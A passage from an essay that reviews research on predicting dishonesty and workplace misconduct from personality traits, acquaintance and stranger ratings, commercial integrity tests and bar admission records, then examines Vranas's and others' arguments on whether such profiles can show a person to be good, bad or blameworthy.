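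Self-control had the strongest correlation with harmful acts at work, both in people's own reports and in their coworkers', yet Hilbig and colleagues found that it was unrelated to cheating for money. Both results could be right. Many harmful acts at work, such as snapping at a customer, happen when people fail to hold back, but someone lying about a die roll may be calm and doing exactly what they planned. If so, "immoral conduct" is too broad to predict with one trait, and a profile should specify the kind of conduct it covers.

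In a third study, Cohen and colleagues surveyed 553 adults online and compared how well the same traits predicted opinions and past behaviour. Honesty-Humility correlated at −.48 with approval of dirty tricks in negotiation, such as bribery and false promises, but only at −.18 with past stealing, vandalism, smuggling and cheating. The figures for guilt proneness were −.43 and −.13. Respondents were 56 on average, so some were describing thefts from decades earlier, which must have weakened the correlations with past behaviour. Even so, the gap suggests that measuring opinions instead of conduct can make a trait look two or three times as predictive as it is.

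### Lying for somebody else

Unlike the self-serving lies discussed so far, bribery takes two people, and each has to trust the other not to back out or talk. In *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* (2022), Tanner, Linder and Sohn asked students at a French business school to fill in a questionnaire and, three weeks later, to play a bribery game for real money. A "private citizen" could offer a bribe to a "public official". If the official took it, both gained and a third player lost.

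Tanner and colleagues report that students high in Honesty-Humility gave fewer bribes, and that those who regarded any compromise of their integrity as unacceptable were less willing to take them. A measure that identifies people who won't offer a bribe may therefore not be the best one for finding people who will refuse one, although the researchers had expected each trait to reduce both giving and taking.

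In the bribery game, honesty and concern for the victim require the same choice. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* (Ścigała, Schild and Zettler, 2020) uses a game in which they conflict. One player has £10 and passes either £1 or all of it to the participant, and the researchers triple that amount. The participant then rolls a die in private and reports a number, which determines how the money is split. If the other player passed on all £10, there is £30 to divide. Reporting a one gives it all to the other player, each higher number gives the participant £6 more, and a six leaves the other player with nothing.

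A participant can therefore lie by reporting too high a number out of greed or too low a number out of generosity. In the first of three studies, participants who had received the full £10 reported an average of 3.51, almost exactly the 3.5 expected from honest reports. Some may still have lied, because reports that were too high and too low could cancel out in the average.

Some participants in the top tenth for Honesty-Humility seem to have lied, at their own expense, to repay another player who had trusted them. About 57 percent of the sixes expected by chance were missing from this group's reported die rolls, and the group reported too many fours, which split the money nearly evenly. There was no clear sign of missing sixes when the other player had passed on only £1.

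This finding is fragile. The top tenth contained only about 85 people in the full-trust condition, so about 14 should have rolled a six, and about six reported one. In the second study, with 2,230 Americans, about half of the ones and twos were missing, which is what greed would produce, but the sixes were not. In the third, with 3,137 people in the UK, 28 percent of the top group's sixes were missing, compared with 5 percent in the bottom group, but 37 percent of the top group's twos were missing too. Ścigała and colleagues also chose the top tenth after looking at the data, and in the third study the effect disappeared when they used the top quarter instead.

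Across all three studies, people higher in Honesty-Humility still reported lower numbers on average, so the trait predicted how much they kept for themselves. This fits psychologists' definition of the trait as a tendency to deal fairly with others even when one could exploit them without consequences. A person can meet that definition and still lie when the truth would leave a trusting partner with nothing. An employer who needs accurate laboratory records would want to know about both selfish lies and lies told to help someone else.

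It is also unclear whether these participants were repaying trust or just disliked unequal outcomes, since a player who passes on all £10 has nothing left. Researchers could separate the two motives by giving that player an extra £30 at the start that the participant could not touch. Reporting a six would then leave both players with £30. Participants who wanted equality would have no reason to hide a six, while those who wanted to repay trust might still hide it.

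## How well do acquaintances, employers and licensing bodies judge character?

The cheating studies mostly relied on self-descriptions. People applying for a job or a licence have good reason to give flattering answers, so employers and licensing boards also ask people who know the applicant, form their own impression, buy a commercial test or search the applicant's record.

### What acquaintances agree on

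Westra defends everyday judgements of character against a sceptical argument based on Miller's theory. If most people have mixed traits, which are neither virtues nor vices, then words like "honest" and "cruel" misdescribe nearly everyone we apply them to. Westra compares us to doctors who know of only two viruses, both rare. One causes symptoms A and B, and the other causes C and D. Most of their patients have a third, unknown virus, which sometimes causes B and sometimes C. The doctors diagnose the first virus when they see B and the second when they see C, so a patient who visits several doctors gets contradictory diagnoses. If our words for character fit people this badly, a person's acquaintances should often disagree about whether he is kind or cruel.

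Westra replies that they largely agree. He cites a meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones, a 2013 study by Cohen and colleagues, and a 2014 study by Helzer and colleagues, who wrote their own questionnaire about virtues such as fairness, compassion and temperance.

| What people rated | Whose ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and Conscientiousness (Connelly and Ones) | Two observers | .40 and .44 |
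| Agreeableness and Conscientiousness (Connelly and Ones) | The person and observers | .71 and .82 |
| Honesty-Humility, college students | The person and someone who knows them well | .52 to .54 |
| Honesty-Humility, more varied groups (Cohen and colleagues) | The person and an acquaintance | .43 to .50 |
| Single moral traits (Helzer and colleagues) | Various | .15 to .42 |
| Relative strength of a person's virtues (Helzer and colleagues) | The person and acquaintances | .73 |
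| Relative strength of a person's virtues (Helzer and colleagues) | Different acquaintances | .66 |

The figures of .71 and .82 are too high to be plain correlations with a single observer's ratings. If observers are interchangeable and any two observers' ratings correlate at .44, a person's own rating can correlate at most √.44, or .66, with one observer's. The same limit applies to predicting a single act from a long record of conduct. The higher figures probably come from averaging several observers' ratings or correcting for measurement error. The Big Five also measure morality only indirectly, since some of the altruism questions ask whether the person is courteous and whether others like them, so the figures for Honesty-Humility are more relevant.

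The last two rows also need careful interpretation. Suppose one friend gives Nora, the sales manager, 5 for loyalty, 4 for compassion and 3 for temperance, while another gives her 4, 3 and 2. Their scores all differ, but they rank the three traits in the same order. If most people seem more loyal than temperate, though, two observers could agree on that order without knowing anything distinctive about Nora. The summer camp researchers avoided this problem by scoring each child relative to the camp's average. Without this adjustment, a correlation of .73 partly reflects what people in general are like.

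### Agreement and accuracy

Even strong agreement between observers would not refute Miller, because a correlation measures how similarly they rank people, not how accurately they describe them. Suppose everyone has a mixed trait, but half of them help on 80 of 100 occasions and the other half on 40. Two observers each watch a person on ten different occasions and record how often they help. The variance of people's true rates is .04, and chance adds .02 on average to the variance of each observer's scores, so the two sets of scores correlate at .04 divided by .06, or about .67. That is higher than either of the real figures for two observers, although nobody in the example helps reliably enough to meet a demanding standard of compassion.

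The doctors would partly agree for the same reason if some patients with the third virus mostly had symptom B and others mostly had C. Agreement is therefore good evidence that people differ in stable, detectable ways, as a predictive profile requires, but it does not show that the more helpful half are compassionate.

Observers could also agree because they share a mistake. Two people who both believe that women are kind and men are brave will tend to agree about men and women they hardly know. Westra answers that observers agree more as they get to know someone better, which we would not expect if they relied only on stereotypes. This answer is weaker against the worry that observers share gossip, because people who know someone well often know each other too, and one story about an unpaid loan may reach all of them. A person's view of their own character may also match a friend's because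 the friend believed what the person said.

The best way to test how well others judge a person's character is to compare their ratings with the person's conduct. Westra reports that observers' ratings of Agreeableness and Conscientiousness predict important life outcomes better than people's own ratings alone. Reputation could produce some of these outcomes, though, since a manager who hears that someone is dependable may promote them whether or not it is true. Acquaintances' ratings of Honesty-Humility also predict how fairly people behave in the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. This evidence is more convincing because it measures the player's own choice, not how others respond to the player's reputation.

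Westra also argues that Miller's evidence comes from the wrong situations. The helping experiments mostly test whether people help strangers, but we usually judge compassion by how someone treats friends, relatives and colleagues. Research cited by Westra found that people spend roughly 40 percent of their social time on their five closest friends and relatives, and another 20 percent on the next ten. If most people help those they know much more reliably than strangers, many of them may be compassionate in the ordinary sense. This is a prediction, and Westra says testing it will require measures of everyday conduct.

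This defence of ordinary judgement should worry an employer. Nora's friends would agree that she is scrupulous about money, and they would be right about how she treats them. But she pads her expense claims, and an employer would learn no more about that from ten friends' references than from one. Whoever checked her receipts at her last job would be a better source.

Friends may also be reluctant to give low ratings. In Helzer and colleagues' research, observers agreed less about students than about people from the wider community. Westra reports that this may be because the students' acquaintances avoided negative ratings, or because moral character is less settled at that age.

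### What strangers can tell from a paragraph

A stranger has no friendship to protect but has seen almost nothing of the person's conduct. In a 2017 doctoral dissertation, *Text-Based Unethical Behavior Forecasting*, Kim tested whether strangers could detect dishonesty from one short piece of writing.

In the first study, 195 adults in a mobile laboratory in Pittsburgh had five minutes to search 20 grids for pairs of numbers that added up to 10. They put their worksheets in a recycling bin, wrote their totals on a payment form and earned 25 cents for each pair they claimed. A hidden number linked each worksheet to its form, so Kim could count how many pairs each person had invented.

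Participants also imagined applying for their dream job and described either a mistake they had made at work or a difficult dilemma they had faced there. They were told to answer honestly but to make themselves look like the best possible candidate. Their answers averaged 76 words. About 15 strangers read each answer and rated the writer's moral character from 1 to 5.

Writers with higher average ratings cheated less. The correlation was −.41 for the question about a mistake and −.24 for the one about a dilemma. These figures are imprecise because fewer than 100 writers answered each question. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about −.56 to −.23 and from −.42 to −.04, respectively. The writers' own Honesty-Humility scores correlated only −.05 with cheating, which is surprising because the trait predicts cheating well in other studies.

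"Predicted" overstates this result, because participants wrote down their totals before they answered the interview question. Having just claimed five extra pairs might change how someone describes a past mistake. Employers need to predict misconduct from answers given before it happens.

Averaging several judges' ratings helped, as averaging repeated acts does. Kim asked six students to rate the same answers, and their averages predicted cheating about as well as the larger group's. For the question about a mistake, the average of two judges had a reliability of .60 and the average of six had .82. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same figures if two single judges correlate at .43. Each student's ratings of the answers to this question were related to cheating on their own. For the dilemma, only one student's ratings were clearly related to cheating and a second's were borderline, so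 a single interviewer could easily have learned nothing from the answers.

Kim's later studies used other kinds of misconduct, and the results were less impressive.

| Misconduct | Writers | How strangers' ratings were related to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming pairs they had not found | 195 | −.41 and −.24, depending on the question |
| Harmful acts at work, by the writer's own report | 495 | −.16 to −.23, depending on the question |
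| Harmful acts at work, by a coworker's report | 174, of whom 87 had a coworker who replied | No significant relation for the mistake or the dilemma |
| Lying and cheating in two online tasks | 606 | No significant relation for ratings of overall moral character |

The coworkers' reports provide too little data to support Kim's conclusion that strangers judged the writers more accurately than coworkers did. The 87 coworkers were divided among three interview questions, and for the two questions Kim formally tested, neither the strangers' nor the coworkers' ratings were significantly related to misconduct.

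The online study also tested what happens when writers try to impress, by offering some of them a $25 gift card if judges ranked them in the top 5 percent. Among the quarter of writers who said they had tried hardest to look good, those whom strangers rated as more conscientious from their answer about a mistake cheated less, as did those rated as more guilt-prone from their answer about a dilemma. Ratings based on a third question showed no such link. Kim takes this as a sign that people reveal things they cannot control when they try to impress. It would be an important finding if it held up, but the two groups had only 42 and 50 writers, and Kim used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance.

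Kim also used a computer program to count certain kinds of words, which showed some of what the judges had missed:

- Writers who used more angry or sad words about a mistake behaved worse. Judges gave lower ratings to the angry writers but not to the sad ones.
- Judges preferred writers who often used words like "she" and "they" when describing a dilemma, perhaps because these writers seemed to be thinking of others. In two of three groups, such writers behaved worse.
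- The third question asked how an employer would describe the writer. Those who used more words about achievement behaved worse and those who used more words about belonging behaved better, but neither affected the judges' ratings.

Judges also tended to see people as more conscientious if they seemed to want wealth and status. Averaging over more judges would not correct mistakes like these, because it cancels only errors that differ between judges.

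### Tests that employers can buy

Employers can also buy questionnaires. Some are "integrity tests", meant to identify dishonest applicants, while others measure personality more broadly. Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues (2026) studied two broad tests from the company Hogan in *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors*. One test covers everyday personality, and the other covers "derailing" tendencies, such as attention-seeking and quiet resistance to authority, that can damage a person's career when they are under stress.

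The analysis covered about 700 American workers, who rated 360 statements across the two tests. About six months after the first test, they reported how often they had committed 11 kinds of misconduct, from theft to deliberately slow work. The tests' 18 scales together explained 8 to 16 percent of the differences between people, depending on the kind of misconduct. For theft, the figure was 13 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of about .36.

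Some of this is chance, because with 700 people, 18 columns of random numbers would explain about 2.6 percent on average. The usual adjustment for this lowers the range to roughly 6 to 14 percent.

Results for a single scale are also easy to misread. Ambition was almost unrelated to destroying property, with a correlation of −.04, but its coefficient was −.34 once the researchers included the other 17 scales. Among people with similar scores on those scales, the less ambitious reported more destruction. A manager who rejected applicants for low ambition alone would prevent almost no damage.

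Boudreaux and colleagues cite larger estimates from meta-analyses. In one, the Big Five explained about 19 percent of workplace misconduct. In another, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy explained about 28 percent. The studies measured different traits, and the meta-analyses combined many kinds of misconduct that Boudreaux and colleagues kept separate. They also corrected their correlations for measurement error:

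corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the test × reliability of the conduct measure)

If the two measures have reliabilities of .80 and .70, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation from .28 to .37. The corrected figure is a reasonable estimate of how closely a trait is related to conduct, but it exaggerates how well an employer can predict conduct, because the employer has to use the test with its errors.

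Estimates also depend on who reports the misconduct. In Kim's research, people's own personality ratings predicted their self-reported harmful acts slightly better than strangers' ratings did, but strangers' ratings were better at predicting the invented answers that Kim counted directly. Boudreaux and colleagues relied entirely on self-reports and acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. Company records avoid this problem but include only misconduct that somebody noticed.

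Three of the four authors work for Hogan Assessment Systems, the company behind both tests, yet the paper declares no conflict of interest. The researchers suggest that employers would benefit from using the two tests together. They did not register their analysis plan in advance, and they withheld the raw data as proprietary, though they published their processed data and code. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, and a company trying to oversell its tests would be unlikely to publish figures as low as 8 to 16 percent. But a test publisher can choose which of its studies to release, so outsiders should check the results with new data before employers rely on them.

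### Lawyers' records and later discipline

American states require would-be lawyers to show good moral character before licensing them. They collect applicants' personal histories on the assumption that past conduct reveals who will become a problem lawyer. The Law School Admission Council's *A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline* tested this assumption in Connecticut. It used the files of lawyers admitted between 1989 and 1992 to compare those who were later disciplined with others.

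The study covered 1,343 applicants. Some information in their files was associated with a higher risk of discipline, but it predicted discipline extremely poorly. The increase in risk was so slight that a board would be very unlikely to refuse anyone because of it.

Even a warning sign that doubles the risk of discipline may be of little use in screening applicants. Suppose 2 in 100 lawyers face discipline, but 4 in 100 of those with unpaid debts do. A board that refused every applicant with unpaid debts would turn away 96 people who would never have been disciplined for every 4 who would.

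The Connecticut study could follow only people the state had admitted. If the board had already refused the worst applicants, their later conduct could not appear in the results, and the files would look less predictive than they were. Disciplinary records also miss misconduct that nobody reports. The study is therefore good evidence that the files could not reliably predict which admitted people would be disciplined, but weaker evidence about those the board might have refused.

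Some critics believe the character inquiry mainly protects the profession's reputation. It could do that without predicting how lawyers will behave, so a board that defends its inquiry as protection for clients should have to show that it identifies lawyers who would harm them.

### Why most of the people flagged may be honest

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a chain of shops and 50 of them would steal if hired. A test flags 70 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 20 percent of the other 950. It therefore flags 35 people who would steal and 190 who would not, so only about 16 percent of the 225 people flagged would steal.

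This share depends heavily on how common thieves are, even if the test works equally well in every group.

| Future thieves per 1,000 applicants | Thieves flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 199 | 2% |
| 50 | 35 | 190 | 16% |
| 200 | 140 | 160 | 47% |

The test is still useful to the chain. Of the 775 applicants it does not flag, only 15 would steal, so hiring from this group reduces the share of thieves from 5 percent to about 2 percent. But the chain would turn away more than five honest people for every thief it avoided. Whether that is fair is a moral question and can't be settled with these figures. A manager would be wrong to assume that a flagged applicant is a thief, since about five out of six flagged applicants would not steal.

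In the hypothetical test, being flagged correlates with stealing at .26, which is not unusually low. Honesty-Humility correlates with cheating about as strongly. A test with a correlation of this size can improve a large group of hires even if it is wrong about most of the people it flags.

### Designing a better assessment

The chain could treat the test as a reason to look more closely. If it contacted previous employers about the 225 people flagged, and this second check had the same error rates as the first, it would flag about 25 of the 35 thieves and 38 of the 190 honest people. About 39 percent of those flagged twice would be thieves, but about half of the original 50 thieves would now get through.

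The improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If a previous employer only repeats a rumour that already influenced the first check, the second check will flag the same people. Two informants who observed different things are therefore usually more useful than five who heard the same story. An assessor should ask informants separately, choose people who saw the applicant in different settings, and ask how they know what they report.

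Asking about specific conduct also helps. Kim describes a model by the psychologist David Funder in which an accurate judgement requires four things: the person does something relevant, and the judge has a chance to observe it, notices it and interprets it correctly. A former manager who never saw Nora's expense claims cannot meet the second requirement, however well she knows Nora. She might guess if asked "Is Nora honest?", but could say that she doesn't know if asked "Did you check Nora's expense claims, and how many had no receipt?"

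Kim found some evidence that narrower questions work better. When strangers read the answers about a mistake, ratings of the writers' conscientiousness had a correlation of −.51 with cheating, compared with −.41 for ratings of their moral character. Both figures come from the same 99 writers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but Kim had used a different group to choose conscientiousness for this question.

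Faking is harder to prevent. In Kim's online study, writers rated how hard they had tried to look good on a five-point scale. The chance of a $25 gift card raised the average rating from 2.6 to 3.3, and a job is worth far more. Hilbig and colleagues' results suggest that lie scales will not identify dishonest applicants. Employers can reduce faking by asking about events that someone else can confirm. Test publishers should also report how well their tests work for real applicants, because volunteers have much less reason to fake.

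The chain can learn how well its assessment works only by recording what happens afterwards. If it hires only people who pass, it won't find out how many of the others would have been honest, the same gap as in the Connecticut study. For a trial period, it could give everyone the test, leave the scores unopened, hire as usual and compare the scores with losses a year later. Managers should not see the scores before then, because they would watch flagged staff more closely and so catch more of them stealing.

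A small employer would struggle to measure on its own how well a test detects thieves. A shop that hires 40 people a year, 5 percent of whom steal, would have only about ten known thieves after five years, even if it caught every one. If the test had flagged seven of the ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Employers could get a usable answer much sooner by pooling their results, if they all counted the same acts as theft.

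## Can a predictive profile show that someone is good, bad or blameworthy?

A chain of shops may decide not to hire anyone whom a test flags as a likely thief. That is a decision about risk, and managers can make it without believing that the rejected applicants are bad people. But a manager can easily go from judging an applicant "likely to steal" to thinking she is "dishonest", then "a bad person", and finally that she "deserves what she gets". Each step needs a moral premise that the test does not supply.

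| Judgement | What a predictive profile contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A trait is good or bad | What people with the trait tend to do, and what results | Whether results, reasons or both make a trait good |
| A person is good or bad overall | How the person acts in many situations | How to weigh good conduct against bad |
| A person deserves blame for an act | Evidence about who did it and why, and about what others would have done | Whether the act was wrong, and whether anything excuses it |
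| Others may treat the person differently | How likely the person is to cause harm | How large a burden a given risk justifies |

### Good traits and good reasons

Suppose Ruth and Victor own neighbouring shops, and both have given every customer the right change for ten years. Ruth does so because the money belongs to the customers. Victor cares only about his reputation, which keeps customers coming back. Profiles of their conduct at the till would be identical, but philosophers disagree about whether Victor's trait is a virtue.

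In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), Julia Driver defines a virtue as a character trait that systematically produces more good than not. "Systematically" excludes lucky accidents, so a reckless driver's habit does not become a virtue just because it once got someone to hospital in time. On this account, much of judging a trait consists of predicting what it leads a person to do and what happens as a result. If Victor's concern for his reputation produces results as good as those of Ruth's trait, it is as much a virtue as hers. The account still needs two moral premises: a view of which results are good, and the claim that results make a trait a virtue.

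Driver defends the second premise partly with the example of modesty, which she thinks involves underestimating oneself. If she is right, modest people are mistaken about themselves, so modesty cannot be a virtue if virtue requires seeing things correctly.

Aristotelians would call only Ruth honest, because they think an honest person must also act for the right reasons. Victor acts appropriately, but he would see nothing wrong with keeping the money if doing so had no bad consequences for him.

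This difference in reasons also affects what we should predict. Suppose a tourist overpays by £50 on her way to the airport and nobody else notices. Victor has no reason to run after her, but Ruth does. Or suppose each of them discovers that their scales have been overcharging customers for a month. Admitting it would damage Victor's reputation, so he will probably say nothing. A researcher could predict little about either case from ten years of correct change, and would have to find out why each shopkeeper is honest. Driver also has a reason to prefer Ruth's trait if Victor's does harm in cases like these.

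The two accounts disagree more sharply if Victor is so anxious about his reputation that he never risks it, even with tourists. Driver would then have to treat Ruth's and Victor's traits as equally good, while an Aristotelian would still call only Ruth honest.

Good motives are not enough to make someone good. In *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, Vranas (2004) considers a parent who does not want to beat his children but keeps losing his temper and doing so. He argues that this parent may not be bad, but is not good. He adds that someone can have a general wish to do what is right and still have terrible aims, like an anti-Semite who sincerely believes that murdering Jews is right.

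Thomas Hurka's *Virtuous Act, Virtuous Dispositions* (2006) separates the value of acts from the value of traits. Aristotle held that an act is fully virtuous only if it comes from a firm and lasting character. Hurka thinks a single act can be virtuous because of its motive at the time, even if the person has no lasting trait. If Victor feels sorry for the tourist and runs after her for that reason alone, he has acted kindly, even if he would ignore the next one. Hurka's view seems closer to how we normally praise people, since someone who thanks Victor does not first ask about his record. On this view, a profile could correctly describe Victor as rarely kind without making this act any less kind.

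### Vranas's argument about overall goodness

In his 2004 paper, Vranas imagines a man who rescues people from burning buildings and spends his summers helping at a camp for blind children, but also swindles elderly people out of their savings and commits perjury for money. It is hard to say whether he is good or bad. Vranas argues that most of us are like him, although we may never face the situations that would reveal it.

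He calls an act *deplorable* if it is seriously blameworthy and *admirable* if it is highly praiseworthy, which requires going beyond one's duty. A *fragmented* person would act deplorably in an indefinitely large and varied set of situations and admirably in another such set. An *indeterminate* person is neither good, bad nor intermediate, where "intermediate" means better than every bad person and worse than every good one. The argument then runs as follows:

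1. There are many situations in each of which most people would act deplorably.
2. There are many others in each of which most people would act admirably.
3. Therefore most people are fragmented.
4. Anyone who is fragmented is indeterminate.
5. Therefore most people are indeterminate.

Step 3 needs some mathematics, because different people might act deplorably each time. Suppose 75 percent of people do so in each of three million situations. Vranas shows that at least 62.5 percent of people must then act deplorably in more than a third of the situations. If a share *x* of people do so in every situation and everyone else does so in exactly a third, the overall average is x + (1 − x)/3, which reaches 75 percent only if *x* is 62.5 percent. If the people in the first group sometimes behave better than this, the group has to be larger.

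For step 1, Vranas relies mainly on Milgram's obedience experiments and the Stanford prison experiment. In Milgram's experiments, 80 percent of participants went at least halfway up the scale of shocks, and about 80 percent told the researchers afterwards that they had been confident the shocks were real. Multiplying these figures gives 64 percent who knowingly inflicted severe pain, assuming that people who believed in the shocks were as likely to obey as people who did not.

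For step 2, he cites two kinds of experiment in which people behaved well. In one, students walking past a laboratory saw a flash and heard a technician cry out and collapse onto live wires. All but one helped. About 71 percent of the helpers pulled the technician or the equipment clear themselves, and most of them had no relevant training. In the other, a woman on a beach asked a stranger to watch her things, and a man then walked off with her radio. All ten people who had agreed to keep watch chased the thief and stopped him. When the woman had only asked for a light, 4 of 36 people did so.

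Vranas considers these acts admirable because the students could have just reported the accident, and the sunbathers could have followed the thief and shouted. This is fairly convincing for the electrocution but less so for the radio. Someone who has promised to guard a radio and then stops a thief has done well, but "highly praiseworthy" may be too strong. The label matters because, on Vranas's view, the admirable acts keep most people from counting as bad. If these acts were merely decent, his evidence would suggest that most people often behave deplorably and seldom do anything to offset it.

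### Why a mixed record might rule out a verdict

Step 4 depends on Vranas's premise that if each of two people would behave much better than the other in many situations, neither is better overall. He compares a model spouse and parent who is a tyrannical employer with a tyrannical spouse and parent who is a model employer.

The rest follows quite quickly. Call the fragmented man Felix.

1. Imagine a bad person who acts deplorably wherever Felix acts admirably, and neutrally everywhere else. Felix behaves much better in some situations and much worse in others, so he is not better than this bad person.
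2. Every good person and every intermediate person is better than every bad person. Felix is therefore neither good nor intermediate.
3. Now imagine a good person who acts admirably wherever Felix acts deplorably, and neutrally everywhere else. By the same reasoning, Felix is not worse than this good person.
4. Every bad person is worse than every good person, so Felix is not bad.

Vranas compares Felix to a lake with many very hot and many very cold areas, which does not have a mild temperature overall. Whether we call Felix "intermediate" affects how we would use a profile. An average would give Felix the same score as someone who never does anything remarkable, although an employer or a friend would want to treat the two very differently.

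Other views of overall character give different results, and Vranas admits that his own has an awkward one.

| View | What Felix is | Awkward result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (Vranas's view): both goodness and badness require consistent conduct | Neither good, bad nor intermediate | A dictator who murders millions is not bad if he also performs enough varied heroic acts |
| Impurity: enough deplorable conduct makes a person bad | Bad | Many mildly deplorable acts make someone bad, however heroic he is elsewhere |
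| Averaging: good and bad conduct offset each other, as in a student's grade average | Good, bad or intermediate, depending on the balance | Someone could be good although he would rape and kill in many situations |

Vranas says that readers who insist that the dictator is bad can make an exception for people whose conduct is extremely deplorable and still accept that other fragmented people are indeterminate. Few people would organise a mass murder, so this exception hardly changes his conclusion about most of us.

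A more damaging objection concerns the balance between admirable and deplorable conduct. Suppose Felix would act admirably in 99 percent of serious situations and deplorably in 1 percent, while his brother would do the reverse. If the number of situations is large enough, both are fragmented. Vranas can say that Felix behaves better more often, but given his premise about comparisons, he cannot say that Felix is the better person. Most people would say so, which is a reason to keep some role for averaging, perhaps with a limit on how much good conduct can excuse. We can learn the percentages from a profile, but not whether 99 rescues make up for one swindle.

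### What the Stanford prison study adds

In August 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues randomly assigned 24 young men to act as guards or prisoners in a university basement. They planned to run the prison for two weeks but stopped on the sixth day. Guards had insulted the prisoners and made them clean toilets with their bare hands and pick thorns out of blankets that the guards had dragged through bushes. Zimbardo argued that the situation had turned ordinary people cruel.

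Vranas says that 100 percent of the guards in the Stanford prison experiment behaved deplorably, based on Zimbardo's statement that every guard was abusive at one time or another. But Zimbardo's team also reported that only about a third were consistently hostile, while others were tough but fair and a few did small favours for prisoners. Vranas answers that even the kinder guards never interfered with the cruel ones. Failing to intervene may well deserve blame, but it is a different kind of conduct from humiliating someone, and the 100 percent figure combines the two.

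Later archival research casts doubt on Zimbardo's account of why the guards were cruel. *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed* (Perry, 2025) describes a 2018 book by the historian Thibault Le Texier. Le Texier found that the research team coached the guards beforehand on how to create a hostile environment, gave them rules and procedures for dehumanising the prisoners, and reprimanded guards who were too lenient. Some guards nevertheless smuggled in food and cigarettes, and one quit. In Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, researchers who studied the archive tapes conclude that merely giving people the role of guard did not make them cruel.

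In his reply to critics, *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*, Zimbardo maintained that none of them had produced substantial evidence against the study's main conclusion. The Psychologist's *Debate about ideas, not about personalities* (2018) reports that he and his colleague Craig Haney joined two of the critics in August 2018 in calling for an open and respectful debate.

Vranas wrote before the archive research, but he considered whether the guards had only been doing what the experimenters expected. He cited reports that guards thought the researchers were too soft, and that the worst treatment came at night and at other times when guards believed the researchers were not watching. Those reports come from Zimbardo's team, and they are hard to reconcile with Le Texier's evidence that staff pushed lenient guards to be harsher. Coaching would not fully excuse the guards, since Milgram's participants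 were also following instructions and Vranas blames them. But it makes the prison much more like Milgram's laboratory, where a scientist in charge urged people to be harsh. Vranas needs a large and varied set of situations, and his two main examples now look like versions of the same situation.

Removing the prison study also lowers his estimate that at least about 71 percent of people are fragmented. He reaches that figure in four steps:

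1. Averaging 64 and 100 percent, he estimates that 82 percent of people act deplorably in a typical situation of this kind.
2. He divides 82 by 91, his guess at the percentage of such situations in which the people who often act deplorably actually do so. The result is about 90 percent of people.
3. For admirable acts he similarly divides 69 by 85, which gives about 81 percent.
4. If 90 percent of people are in one group and 81 percent in the other, at least 71 percent must be in both.

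Without the prison, step 1 gives 64 percent. Vranas's method would then put the guess in step 2 at 82, the midpoint between 64 and 100, and the final figure drops to about 59 percent. That is still a majority, but it depends on guesses about how regularly people behave. If exactly the same people act deplorably in every such situation, and the same is true of admirable acts, the data show only that at least 33 percent are fragmented (64 + 69 − 100). Hartshorne and May found low consistency among schoolchildren, which suggests that this extreme is unlikely. When people are less consistent, more of them commit both kinds of act, so more of them are fragmented.

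### Extreme situations and ordinary ones

Few of us will ever be asked to give a stranger electric shocks, so Vranas tries to show that people behave deplorably in more natural settings too. His examples are uneven. In one study, 21 of 22 nurses set out to give a patient an obviously excessive dose of a drug because an unknown doctor had ordered it by phone. The result did not recur in a later study, where nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues. In a separate study, a man posing as a government agent invited students to help burgle an office. Only one of 20 agreed when told they would have no immunity from prosecution. When promised immunity, nine of 20 agreed, which is disturbing but still not most of them.

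Vranas's main reply is that the significance of the behaviour matters, not how ordinary the situation is, and that seriously blameworthy behaviour is never trivial. He accepts that your mother may not be good, even after a lifetime of kindness, if she would have been a sadistic guard in Zimbardo's prison. He surveyed 32 psychology students, asking them to suppose that their best friend would inexcusably refuse them easy help in some very unlikely situation, such as a flood or a war. Twenty-six said this was relevant to the friend's character, and about half of those thought it more relevant than admirable conduct in everyday life.

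The survey modestly supports his view. It shows that hypothetical conduct can count when we judge someone, but a friend who would refuse *you* easy help is a particularly damning example. The students might have been more forgiving of a friend who would obey a scientist. It also seems wrong for remote hypothetical failings to cancel a lifetime of actual kindness, because that kindness has already done people good.

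Someone making a prediction should weight situations by how likely they are to arise, so an employer can reasonably ignore how a bookkeeper would behave in a mock prison. Someone judging whether a person is good or bad overall may want to give rare but serious situations much more weight, as Vranas does.

In a footnote, Vranas also mentions the possibility that most people behave deplorably only when they can shift responsibility to someone else, such as an experimenter or an institution. He replies that these situations are still many and varied, so people would still be fragmented. But such a pattern would be very useful for prediction. A hospital that knew its nurses were careful except when a doctor gave orders by phone could ban phone orders, whatever it thought of the nurses' characters.

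### Whether we could recognise the exceptions

Even if most people are indeterminate, we might be able to pick out the few who are good. Most people do not have green eyes, yet we can easily tell who does. In his 2009 paper, Vranas argues that goodness is not like this:

1. Most people are fragmented, so before we know anything about a person, we should think it likely that she is fragmented.
2. What we learn about a person should almost never change that probability by much.
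3. A fragmented person is neither good, bad nor intermediate.
4. Therefore we are almost never justified in calling a particular person good, bad or intermediate.

He compares this to believing that your lottery ticket will win, a belief that is sometimes true but that the evidence does not justify. The argument concerns only overall verdicts, so it does not rule out judgements that an act was wrong or that someone is honest.

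Step 2 rests on Vranas's Approximate Independence Condition: we should treat a person's conduct in different situations as nearly unrelated, so that learning how she behaved in two of them should barely change our expectations about two others. He bases this on the low correlations from the consistency studies. If a device produces numbers by a rule we cannot discover, we should treat the numbers as random even though they are not. He thinks we should treat people's conduct the same way, without claiming that it really is random.

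Vranas points out that step 2 does not then follow at once. Suppose someone tossed a fair coin ten times, and you learn that the first six tosses were heads. You should still give the seventh toss an even chance of heads, but your estimate of the total number of heads should rise from five to eight. Similarly, learning of one deplorable act might raise your estimate of how many deplorable acts a person would commit in all, and so of the chance that she is fragmented.

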